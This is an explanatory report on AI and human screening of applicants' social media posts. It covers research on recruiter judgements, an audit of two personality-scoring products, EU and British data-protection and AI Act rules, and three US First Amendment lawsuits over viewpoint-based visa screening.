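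The ratings may have predicted nothing partly because recruiters judged the same profile differently. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the students, agreement on suitability was only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement that low limits a rating's correlation with any outcome to about 0.48, which still leaves room for some prediction, so disagreement alone does not explain the result.

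Recruiters also rated women as more suitable than men, and white students as more suitable than Black or Hispanic ones. Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation, though the comparison included only 29 Black and 45 Hispanic students. The researchers looked again at the 36 profiles with the lowest ratings. Nineteen contained swearing, 17 showed parties or drinking, and 13 belonged to students who were visibly non-white or had traditionally non-white names. Those 13 students made up 36% of the low-rated group, compared with 22% of all the students. This difference is weak evidence by itself because the group is so small, but it fits the gap in the ratings.

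The design could have weakened the link, because the recruiters were not hiring for the jobs that the students eventually took and, unlike most employers, did not also read a CV. In a smaller earlier study, which Van Iddekinge and colleagues summarise, research assistants rated students' personalities from their Facebook profiles. For 56 of those students, the ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness were related to later job performance, but the ratings of the other three traits were not.

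Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020), in *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, tested whether adding structure to the recruiters' method, for example by training the raters, would improve predictions of job performance and of plans to leave. It did not appear to, but the test covered only 81 people, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

The team also examined 266 Facebook pages and found that many revealed age, ethnicity or religion. In a separate sample of 140 job seekers, recruiters' judgements were related to gender and marital status as well as to education, training and swearing. According to the University of Iowa (2021), recruiters rated single applicants lower than those who were married or in a relationship.

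These studies tested general impressions. The screening companies Fama and Ferretly mainly sell a narrower service, a search for threats, harassment and other misconduct. A credible threat against colleagues is worth knowing about even if a general impression of a student's Facebook page is useless. To show that misconduct flags help, researchers would have to follow people who were hired despite being flagged, along with similar colleagues who were not flagged, and compare the two groups at work.

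### An audit of two personality products

Software can also judge applicants' personalities from what they have written. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*, tested two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both rated candidates on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI called "calculativeness"), and Humantic AI also scored five other traits. Employers could rank applicants by how closely they matched an ideal candidate. The four shared traits come from DiSC, a personality test whose own website advises against using it to screen job applicants.

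The auditors checked whether a product gave the same person the same scores when nothing relevant had changed, not whether the scores matched the person's real personality. A product whose scores vary in this way cannot be accurate, whatever that personality is.

The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in computing, engineering and data science, who supplied CVs, LinkedIn profiles and, in 32 cases, Twitter accounts. In each experiment, they changed one feature of the input and compared the two sets of scores. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation across the traits, where 1 means that both versions put the students in the same order. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, the auditors required a correlation of at least 0.90.

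| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 (27 students with no LinkedIn link in their CV) |
| Adding a LinkedIn link to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Scoring the same CV again a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Scoring the same person's LinkedIn page 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

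The auditors compared Crystal's scores for a PDF of each CV with its scores for the plain text. Using the PDF roughly doubled the steadiness scores of two students and halved those of two others. If Ana Souza, the invented engineer, applied to a firm that used Crystal, her ranking could depend on the file format of her CV.

Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. A LinkedIn page and a CV contain different text, and people update their LinkedIn pages over seven months. The auditors also scored the CVs with and without LinkedIn links about four months apart. But both companies let employers compare one applicant's score from a CV with another's from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the source hardly affects the score.

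Humantic AI's results for LinkedIn links arose because the software permanently connected an email address and a LinkedIn link when both appeared in the same CV. When the auditors then submitted a page containing only the email address, they got back a profile drawn from LinkedIn, including name, photograph and job history. In one case the software attached a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. If that person later applied for a job through the same system, it could score them on the student's career. A CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" also changed the score for the linked LinkedIn page.

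Humantic AI also made the common error of matching an account to the wrong person when it linked a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer with the same name. The opt-out form on its website did not appear to work, because the scores stayed on the system and the auditors could still generate new ones.

Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither explained how it had tested this. A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined, which protected their independence but meant giving up possible access to the company's data and models. They could not rule out that the company changed its software afterwards.

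The audit also studied only a small group of technical students. It did not test the "job fit" and "match" scores that employers would use to rank people, or follow any hiring decisions. It shows that employers should not have relied on either product's personality scores in 2021, but it cannot show how either product performs now. Employers can still buy this kind of rating from Ferretly.

### What an audit of post screening would need

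The results for Crystal and Humantic AI do not show how often Fama or Ferretly misclassifies a post. Most of the audit dealt with CVs and LinkedIn pages, and Humantic AI often failed to produce any profile from a Twitter account. Audits of CV screening, such as Privacy International's, do not measure this either, because a CV rarely contains jokes, quotations, slurs or replies to someone else's post. A tool could also pass New York City's bias audit while misclassifying everyone's posts at the same rate.

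Auditors could adapt Rhea and colleagues' method. With volunteers' written permission, they could order two reports on each person from each company, a week apart, and check whether the same posts got the same flags. The volunteers would list their real accounts so that auditors could find errors in matching accounts to people. Independent readers would judge every flag and a random sample of unflagged posts. At the advertised prices, four reports on each of 94 people would cost about $12,000, plus any set-up fees. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions for their audit of Crystal and Humantic AI.

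Auditors should test the product as customers use it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, give the example of Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. The testers had used the default confidence setting of 80%, and Amazon objected that they should have used its recommended 99%. An audit of Ferretly should likewise cover reports without the optional review by human analysts, since some recruiters will see only those.

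### Whether an outside screener reduces bias

Screening companies argue that they can hide protected traits from the employer, and the problem they point to is real. Profiles reveal age, ethnicity and religion, and recruiters' judgements vary with some of these traits. In France, the applicant with the Moroccan profile received fewer callbacks because of a home town and a language. A recruiter who receives only a list of threats and harassment cannot react to the applicant's birthplace.

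Removing personal details from a report works only if the recruiter does not search for the applicant herself. A firm that pays for a report can forbid its recruiters to look, but it may not be able to tell if they do. The flagged posts may also reveal what the screening company tried to remove. A post in Arabic or a joke about a church youth group could reveal an applicant's background even without a name or photograph. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the edited reports to people who have never seen the accounts and asking them to guess each applicant's sex, ethnicity and religion. If they guess better than chance, the reports still reveal these traits.

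The screening company can also introduce bias, because some classifiers misjudge certain groups' language more often. Auditors could measure this by comparing how often the company flags harmless posts by members of different groups, with readers from those groups deciding which posts are harmless.

Vecchione and colleagues warn that a manager who receives a "fair" list of applicants may discriminate at a later stage. They cite a review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and these found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

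A direct test would randomly assign employers either to search freely or to use an edited report, then send them matched applicants who differ only in a trait visible online. If free searching produced the French gap, with callback rates of 21.3% and 13.4%, and edited reports eliminated it, researchers would need about 3,100 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. They would need more to detect a partial improvement.

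Employers would have to agree to take part, and recruiters who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual. The trial would also have to record when each employer ordered its report, because an edited report that arrives after the shortlist cannot undo the effect of what a recruiter saw while drawing up the shortlist.

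## European Union and British rules on screening applicants

In the European Union, an employer needs a good reason before it reads an applicant's posts, while an American employer that wants a report on them mainly needs the applicant's signature. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects anyone whose information an organisation in the EU handles, whatever their nationality. It covers public authorities as well as companies, so it would apply both to a Paris firm that looked up Ana Souza and to a French consulate that considered her visa. The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who make or use software to assess applicants, but most of these duties do not yet apply.

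### When an employer may look

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data even if the data are public. Consent is usually a poor ground in hiring, because it must be freely given and an applicant who refuses may be rejected. Employers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests". This ground applies only if the employer has a lawful aim, reading the posts is necessary to achieve it, and the applicant's interests do not outweigh it.

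In 2017 the EU's national data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, addressed candidates' profiles in an opinion on data processing at work. They said that a profile being public does not by itself entitle an employer to use it. An employer may look only if the job makes it necessary, for example to assess a specific risk in a particular role, and must tell candidates, perhaps in the job advertisement. It should consider whether a profile is professional or private. It may not require candidates to accept a friend request, and it should generally delete what it found once it is clear that it will not hire them. The opinion is not binding, but it is the authorities' most direct joint guidance on screening candidates' profiles.

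The dispute is mostly about necessity. An employer can easily justify checking an applicant's LinkedIn page to confirm that she worked on a bridge, but not reading her holiday posts. A screening company could argue that a threat of violence matters in any job and that only a full search would find it. The applicant could answer that this would mean searching everyone's posts for something very few people have written. The 2017 opinion supports the applicant's argument because it ties the search to a risk in the particular job.

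### Political and religious posts

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. Nobody may use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protection also covers data that reveal these things indirectly, so a photograph of Ana at a march would probably be protected.

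In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that a single sensitive item can bring a whole batch of data collected in bulk under the ban. That is a problem for services like Fama's, which read everything and then remove protected traits from the report. Even if the recruiter never sees Ana's religion, the screening company has still used it.

The company's best defence is the exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public". The court requires that the person deliberately chose to show the information to an unlimited audience. A public post about an election could meet that test, but an account that Ana opened only because an American consulate told her to is more doubtful. Even when the exception applies, the employer still needs a legal ground for using the information, and an engineer's vote has nothing to do with her work.

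### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and in most cases the person can demand a human review.

Vendors say that their customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice weakened this defence in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if a recruiter routinely rejects everyone a screening company rates high-risk, the company's rating could break the rule. That is much less likely if the recruiter reads the flagged posts and often disagrees with the rating.

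### Which uses the AI Act classifies as high-risk

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems, including AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, only under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of a high-risk system that closely resembles the products of Fama and Ferretly. The software combines official records with an applicant's "social network history" and online information, then gives the recruiter a risk score or an alert about "controversial online activity".

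The Act exempts tools that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions or only prepare material for an assessment. For instance, it exempts software that checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar. But systems that profile people are never exempt, and the background-check software profiles people.

Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a provider from the rules, because the Commission looks at what the software is for. DHS, by contrast, accepted human review as grounds for exempting a border tool. The Commission also treats linked components as one system, so a vendor would not escape the rules by selling its account matcher, translator and classifier as separate modules that work together.

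In migration, the Act lists four high-risk uses:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing the risk that a person who wants to enter, or has entered, may pose
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- detecting or identifying people, except when checking travel documents

Software that flagged Ana's posts for a consular officer would fall under the second or third use. The Commission would exempt a tool that only translates interview transcripts or summarises them neutrally. A program that only translated Ana's posts might be exempt for the same reason, but one that pointed out contradictions with her visa form would not be. A summary would be harder to classify, because a program that reduces five years of posts to a page has to select which ones to include.

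The Act bans a few practices outright, none of them specific to migration. One is social scoring, which broadly means rating people on their behaviour over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. According to the European Commission, giving migrants a general trustworthiness score based on behaviour "including online activity" may break this ban. ICE's abandoned plan to predict applicants' contribution to society comes close to that description. A narrower score, such as the risk that someone will overstay a visa, is usually legal but classed as high-risk.

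### What providers and users must do, and when

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, test it, document it and register it. For recruitment software, the provider does the conformity check itself, with no outside inspector. The instructions must also state the system's accuracy and the measure used. If Fama kept advertising "over 95%" accuracy in Europe, it would then have to explain, at least to its customers, what the figure measures.

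Users of a high-risk AI system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and make sure any input they control is relevant. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must also tell people when they use such a system in decisions about them. Public authorities must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register their use of it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect six days before the deadline.

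| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for recruitment and migration systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already on the market by then | When their design changes significantly |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The EU gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only gave the EU more time.

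For applicants, the exception for older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. A screening product that a vendor starts selling in the EU in November 2027 can stay on sale to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The scope of the exception will depend largely on whether replacing a product's language model counts as a significant change.

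### A Paris firm orders a report

Suppose a Paris engineering firm with 200 staff shortlists Ana and wants an American company to produce an AI report on her online posts. French labour law adds to the GDPR's requirements, and the AI Act lets countries keep rules that give workers more protection (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Stage | What the firm must do | Law |
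|---|---|---|
| Before ordering | Identify a risk in this job that posts could reveal, and limit the search to it | GDPR |
| | Assess in writing how the search affects applicants' privacy | GDPR |
| | Tell Ana about the search and the method | GDPR, French labour code |
| | Inform the staff committee | French labour code |
| | Sign a contract limiting what the vendor does with her data, and have a legal basis for sending them to the United States | GDPR |
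| Deciding | Have someone with the power to overrule the software read the posts | GDPR |
| Afterwards | Give Ana a copy of her data if she asks, correct errors, and delete the report when it is no longer needed | GDPR |
| From December 2027, unless the product is exempt as an older system | Train the people who oversee the software, keep its logs, tell Ana that it is high-risk AI and, if she asks after a rejection, explain its role | AI Act |

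The firm may well fail at the first step, because a civil engineer's job seldom carries a risk that only her private posts would reveal. Without such a risk, the firm should not order the report.

Even if the Paris firm has a good reason, it may not reject Ana for her political opinions, religion or union activity, all of which French discrimination law protects. It also may not use posts that the vendor got from a locked account by using a fake profile, or Ferretly's self-harm category, which concerns health. A vendor that used AI to read emotions from her face in videos would probably breach the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. That ban does not cover emotions inferred from text.

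The firm would find it hard to defend a personality rating based on her posts, because French law requires recruitment methods to be relevant to their purpose and because Humantic AI and Crystal gave inconsistent scores.

### Whether European states screen visa applicants' posts

No European state appears to have a published programme like the American one. The shared application form for short-stay visas to the Schengen area, which covers most of the EU, does not ask for social media accounts. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence in Migration, Asylum and Border Management* (2026), a discussion paper for national officials, describes tests of AI for checking documents, forecasting migration and organising case files, but does not mention applicants' posts. The list of uses that Todesco and Bahr (2026) take from a 2023 research report does not mention them either, though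 it includes risk profiling and extracting data from mobile phones.

Officials sometimes read posts in individual cases. Norwegian officials have looked at asylum seekers' Facebook profiles to check their identity and history. Germany's asylum office has searched applicants' phones, but in 2023 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the office could not do so routinely at the start of a case, before trying less intrusive methods.

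The Council paper states that humans must make every asylum decision and bases this requirement partly on Article 22. The requirement is stricter than the article, which lets national law authorise automated decisions. It would not prevent a consulate from using software to choose which applicants to investigate, as American agencies do.

The public might not find out if a European consulate started using AI to screen applicants' online posts. The AI Act requires providers and public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database, and anyone will be able to search most of it. But under Article 49 of the Act, migration and law enforcement systems go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access.

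Those entries also omit the summary of a system's effect on fundamental rights and the description of how it works and what data it uses, where a reader would look for any mention of social media. The European Commission's *Annex 8* exempts such systems from the requirement to supply instructions for use. The government can reasonably argue that smugglers and forgers would exploit details of its checks, but this does not justify concealing that a tool exists. In the United States, DHS's public inventory at least discloses CBP's use of NexusXplore.

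### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since February 2026, it has also had looser limits on automated decisions. An organisation can generally let software make significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human review. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as political opinions, which could include a rejection based on someone's posts.

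In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. Some suppliers had built databases of potential candidates by copying information from job sites and social networks. They kept this information indefinitely, and the candidates rarely knew about it. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part.

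The audits show that suppliers handled data carelessly, but the auditors did not measure how often the software misread a post. Suppliers took part voluntarily, so the worst ones may have declined.

Since 2022, the British government's child protection guidance for England has advised schools and colleges to consider searching online for shortlisted candidates, to find incidents they may want to discuss at interview. A later edition added that they should tell candidates about the searches. This fits the 2017 European test fairly well, because the job involves a specific risk, the search covers only a shortlist and the candidate can reply. However, the guidance does not set out how far back to look or what to ignore, and a head teacher looking for signs of danger to children may also find unrelated material, such as a candidate's views on Gaza.

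British visa forms ask applicants whether they have ever expressed views that justify or glorify terrorism, but do not ask for their social media account names. The Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications. Palmiotto's *When is a decision automated* reports that the Home Office maintained the tool only allocated cases and did not decide them. It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a hearing in a court challenge over the tool's use of nationality. The full details of the algorithm are still secret, and there is no sign that it read applicants' posts.

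### Enforcement so far

European regulators have acted against practices close to applicant screening. In 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor stopped the EU asylum agency from monitoring social media to produce reports on migration routes, because the agency had no legal basis for it. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping notes on employees' illnesses, families and religious beliefs. In 2024 the French regulator fined Kaspr, which collected contact details from LinkedIn, €240,000, partly because it had included people who had limited who could see those details.

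No European regulator appears to have fined an employer or a screening company specifically for judging applicants' posts, or anyone for social scoring under the AI Act. This does not show that employers comply, because a recruiter's private search is as hard to detect in Europe as in the United States. Ana's main tool is the right to ask the firm for a copy of the data it holds on her, which it must normally provide free and within a month. The copy will not reveal a search that the recruiter did not record.

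## Three US lawsuits over screening by viewpoint

American judges have ruled on screening by opinion more directly than European regulators have, though mostly for people already in the country. Three sets of plaintiffs have sued the government: associations of university teachers and scholars, three labour unions, and a coalition of technology researchers. Each accuses it of viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speakers differently because of their opinions. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, nearly always forbids this. By early December 2026 each set of plaintiffs had won at least one ruling, but no appeals court had decided whether any of those rulings was right.

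### Who has free-speech rights, and who can sue

Noncitizens living in the United States have free-speech rights, as the Supreme Court said in 1945 when it stopped the deportation of Harry Bridges, an Australian-born union leader. In 1952 it let the government deport former members of the Communist Party, so lawyers still argue about how far those rights protect noncitizens from deportation.

People abroad have much weaker claims. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused entry to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak at their universities. The professors argued that they had a right to hear him. The Supreme Court accepted that their rights were at stake, but held that when the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for a refusal, judges will not look behind it or weigh it against the professors' interest.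 If a consulate refuses Ana Souza, the invented engineer, she has almost no claim of her own. A university that had invited her to lecture could sue, but the court would apply the *Mandel* test.

To sue in federal court, plaintiffs must also have standing, which requires actual or imminent harm. Fear of surveillance is often not enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists challenged an Army programme that collected information about lawful protests. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that feeling deterred by the programme's existence did not give them standing without a specific harm or threat. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad, and some had begun travelling to meet those contacts instead. The Court ruled, again five to four, that the harm had to be "certainly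 impending" and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative danger. Under these rulings, Ana could not sue merely because she had deleted an article out of worry.

Two documentary film organisations, Doc Society and the International Documentary Association, brought the first of these suits in December 2019 over the new question about social media identifiers on visa forms. They argued that it led film-makers abroad to censor themselves. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the suit in August 2023, and the question is still on the forms.

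Individuals already in the country face a further obstacle, because immigration law sends most legal disputes about a deportation to an appeals court, and only after the deportation case has finished. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a regional appeals court, applied this rule to Mahmoud Khalil, the Columbia protest leader, even though he alleged harm that a later ruling could not undo. The Second Circuit had allowed Rümeysa Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi to challenge their detention straight away, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to take up a similar question in Badar Khan Suri's case. Organisations cannot be deported, so they avoid much of this difficulty, which helps to explain why they brought all three suits.

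### The university associations' case

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrests described earlier under Catch and Revoke. They said noncitizen colleagues had stopped speaking publicly, which deprived the associations and their American members of those colleagues' views. The trial judge, Young, let the case proceed because he saw a close connection between that silence and the government's announced plans for arrests and deportations.

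The government's main defence was that it had no policy of deporting people for their opinions. On 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial, Young ruled that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics who joined pro-Palestinian protests, and that its purpose was to chill such speech. He concluded that officials had singled out a few people to frighten many others. This answers much of the *Laird* objection, because the policy was intended to cause fear and the plaintiffs had not brought that fear on themselves.

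According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Young declared the policy unconstitutional on 22 January 2026 and set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel unlawful decisions by government agencies. He also imposed what he called a "sanction", which would let members of the two associations quickly challenge any harmful change to their immigration status. The appeals court suspended the sanction, but the institute does not report any suspension of the rest of the remedy.

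The appeal is before the First Circuit, in Boston. The government filed its most recent brief on 29 October 2026, and at the end of November the court had not set a date for argument.

### The unions' case

The United Auto Workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America sued in New York in October 2025. Their target is broader than the professors', because they object to the monitoring itself as well as to the arrests and cancelled visas. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, a summary of the case with its docket, lists four ways in which the unions say the government violates the First Amendment:

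- It searches lawfully present noncitizens' posts for opinions it dislikes and seeks to punish them.
- It threatens people in order to silence them.
- It makes people in the United States who apply for new visas open their profiles, and counts a refusal against them.
- It stops other members from hearing what their noncitizen colleagues would have said.

The government asked the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, to dismiss the case, mainly for lack of standing. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (EFF, 2026), by the unions' lawyers, including EFF's, summarizes the government's arguments and responds to them. The government said that the unions were complaining about action it might take in future, and that no member faced a sufficiently imminent threat. It disputed that it was monitoring all the unions' members, and suggested that green card holders had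 no reason to worry. In a reply brief in May, the U.S. government (2026) also argued that the order the unions wanted would interfere with the administration of immigration law and conflict with three of its provisions.

The standing argument is a serious one because the *Laird* plaintiffs also objected to officials collecting information about lawful speech. The unions answer that the Army had not singled people out for their opinions, and that the activists in *Laird* could name no consequence except possible future misuse of the information. Here, officials announced which opinions they were looking for, promised to punish the speakers and then publicised the punishments. The unions also submitted a survey of members and the accounts of 23 individuals.

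Their best evidence of harm probably comes from members who have applied for new visas or other immigration benefits, because they do not have to guess whether a rule affects them. The unions can also cite the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Hellerstein. It blocked a New York rule that made applicants for gun licences list their social media accounts, reasoning that the rule made them "effectively forfeit their right to pseudonymous speech on social media". The government can reply that a state may have less freedom to question its own residents than a consulate has to question foreigners. That reply is weaker when the foreigner already lives in New York and is applying to USCIS.

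In May 2026 the unions argued to Hellerstein that a new Supreme Court ruling, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, supported their standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. First Choice runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey. It had gone to federal court over a state demand for its donors' names, which it said would frighten supporters away. The comparison helps the unions because the harm in both cases is that people withdraw once they know officials may identify them. But New Jersey had sent its demand to one named organisation, while most of the unions' members have received no demand.

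On 1 October 2026 Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the unions had standing both on behalf of their members and because of harm to their own work, and that the immigration statutes did not prevent him from hearing the suit. He ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and set a conference for 21 October. As of early December, there appears to have been no ruling on whether the monitoring is lawful.

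At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The unions must now prove that the separate activities of several agencies amount to the single surveillance programme they describe. They may also struggle to show that the government checks everyone. USCIS, for example, checked only a small fraction of its applicants in 2025. That does not weaken the claims of members who must renew student, exchange or H-1B visas, because the State Department requires a review of their accounts.

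### The research coalition's case

The third suit concerns applicants' work, which officers learn about partly from their online profiles. On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced that the State Department would refuse visas to foreigners responsible for or complicit in "censorship" of Americans. The internal memo behind the announcement gave examples such as officials who threaten to arrest people over posts on American platforms, fine the platforms or demand users' private data. In July the department used the policy to cancel the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues, and family members.

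In December the department extended the policy to people who hold no public office. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a cable told consular officers to search H-1B applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, "trust and safety" (protecting a platform's users from abuse) or combating misinformation. Officers who found such work were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it, and the court took the cable's wording from a report by the broadcaster NPR.

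Later that month Rubio took action against five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about X's duties under European law. The other four ran private organisations that study or oppose online abuse and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable. Rubio told others in the field to "reverse course" and said he was ready to expand the list.

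The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Ahmed and another of the five, Clare Melford, lead organisations that belong to it. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no harm of its own and that courts should defer to immigration decisions. It also said that the policy covered conduct, namely helping foreign governments to censor Americans. Its lawyer told the court that people who merely argued for more moderation, and had no link to a foreign government, had "nothing to fear".

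On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg found, in a preliminary opinion, that the coalition was likely to win.

**Standing.** Boasberg found that the policy had damaged the coalition's own work. Members had withdrawn from its reports and meetings, and it was splitting its annual summit in two so that nobody would have to cross the US border. He distinguished *Clapper* because the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had threatened to go further, so the coalition's members did not have to speculate about whether officials would use the policy against people like them.

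The government said the policy was limited to people involved with a foreign government, but it had not tied any of the private researchers among its five examples to the use of foreign state power. When Boasberg pressed the government's lawyer on this, the lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people. Boasberg also pointed out that a foreigner who campaigned for less moderation would have nothing to worry about, so the policy punished one side of a public argument.

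This reasoning is most persuasive for people who publish research or campaign for stricter rules. A compliance officer or a moderator who removes posts may have no opinion about moderation, and the government can more plausibly call that work conduct. But the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be expression, which makes the distinction harder to draw.

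**Deference.** Boasberg doubted that *Mandel* settled the case, because the policy harms an American organisation's own speech and also reaches people living in the United States. He added that the policy would probably fail the *Mandel* test anyway, because calling private research "censorship" does not make it a legitimate reason for refusing a visa. The government also relied on *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries. Boasberg replied that those restrictions were neutral on their face and followed a worldwide review, while this policy was not neutral and the record contained no such review.

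He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech. But he suspended the whole policy because the lawful uses in the record were few compared with the unlawful ones.

Boasberg issued a stay, which suspends the policy's legal force, rather than an injunction, which tells officials what to do. Immigration law forbids most courts to issue broad injunctions against parts of the deportation system, but a month earlier the appeals court above him had held that this ban does not cover stays. The stay is not limited to the coalition's members. The law firm Fragomen advises that it protects all visa applicants and holders who work or have worked in these fields, and that they should not be refused a visa or lose one because of that work while the stay lasts.

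The two sides then disagreed about how much the stay covered. The coalition asked for clarification in August, and the government opposed the request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists an order of 1 October that partly granted the request. It also lists an order of 4 November confirming that the stay includes a provision it identifies only as "paragraph 8". The institute, which represents the coalition, lists no appeal.

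### What the rulings mean for applicants abroad

| Lawsuit | People already in the United States | Applicants abroad |
|---|---|---|
| University associations | Officials may not arrest, detain or deport students and academics for protected speech | Not covered by the ruling |
| Unions | The unions may sue; no decision yet on whether the monitoring is lawful | No decision on the review of new applicants |
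| Research coalition | The policy on "censorship" probably violates the First Amendment and is suspended | Also suspended for them, because of the harm to an American organisation |

Only Boasberg's ruling helps people who have never been admitted, and it does so indirectly. He protected an American organisation's right to work with a fact-checker in São Paulo, without holding that the fact-checker has First Amendment rights. The fact-checker benefits because the stay suspends the policy for everybody.

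Ana has never worked in content moderation, so the ruling does not affect her. Fragomen notes that the general review of applicants' online presence continues. The officer can still look for "hostile attitudes" in her posts and ask why she helped to organise a march.

An American university or employers' group could try to use Boasberg's reasoning against that review. A test of hostility to American culture or government is hard to call neutral, and a university that lost foreign researchers because of it could argue that it was harmed itself. But the government would have a stronger case for deference than it had in July, because the review mainly concerns people seeking entry and officials can link some of what it looks for, such as support for terrorism, to security. Viewpoint discrimination would also be harder to prove, because Rubio announced his action against the five Europeans and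 gave his reasons, while a consular officer who dislikes Ana's posts can refuse her on ordinary grounds without mentioning them.

Ana's position would improve once she was living in the United States, where she could join a union or professional association that could sue on her behalf. If she later had to renew her visa at a consulate, the government would probably argue that she was again an applicant abroad. The unions' case may help settle this, because some of their members live in the United States and need new visas to return after a trip.

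### Whether any court has ruled on AI

No court appears to have decided whether the government may use AI to judge people's posts. Young's findings on the five students and scholars describe work by analysts and officials, not by AI. Boasberg's case concerned instructions to consular officers, and the reported wording of the cable does not mention software.

The unions' case comes closest. Their complaint describes the monitoring software that agencies have bought, and their brief argues that automated tools appear to let agencies review everyone's posts. This matters for standing because a union member is more likely to be under surveillance if software can read the posts. Hellerstein declined to dismiss the case, but that ruling did not establish that agencies use the software this way.

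Even if the unions prove that the government used AI, this may make little difference to the First Amendment question. If officials may not penalise someone for criticising Israel, the penalty is unlawful even if a program found the criticism, however accurate the program is. A program that mistakes a quotation for the applicant's own opinion would raise a different problem. The unions also claim that agencies designed and ran the monitoring arbitrarily, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act. There, they could argue that an agency acted unreasonably if it relied on software without checking how often the software misread posts.

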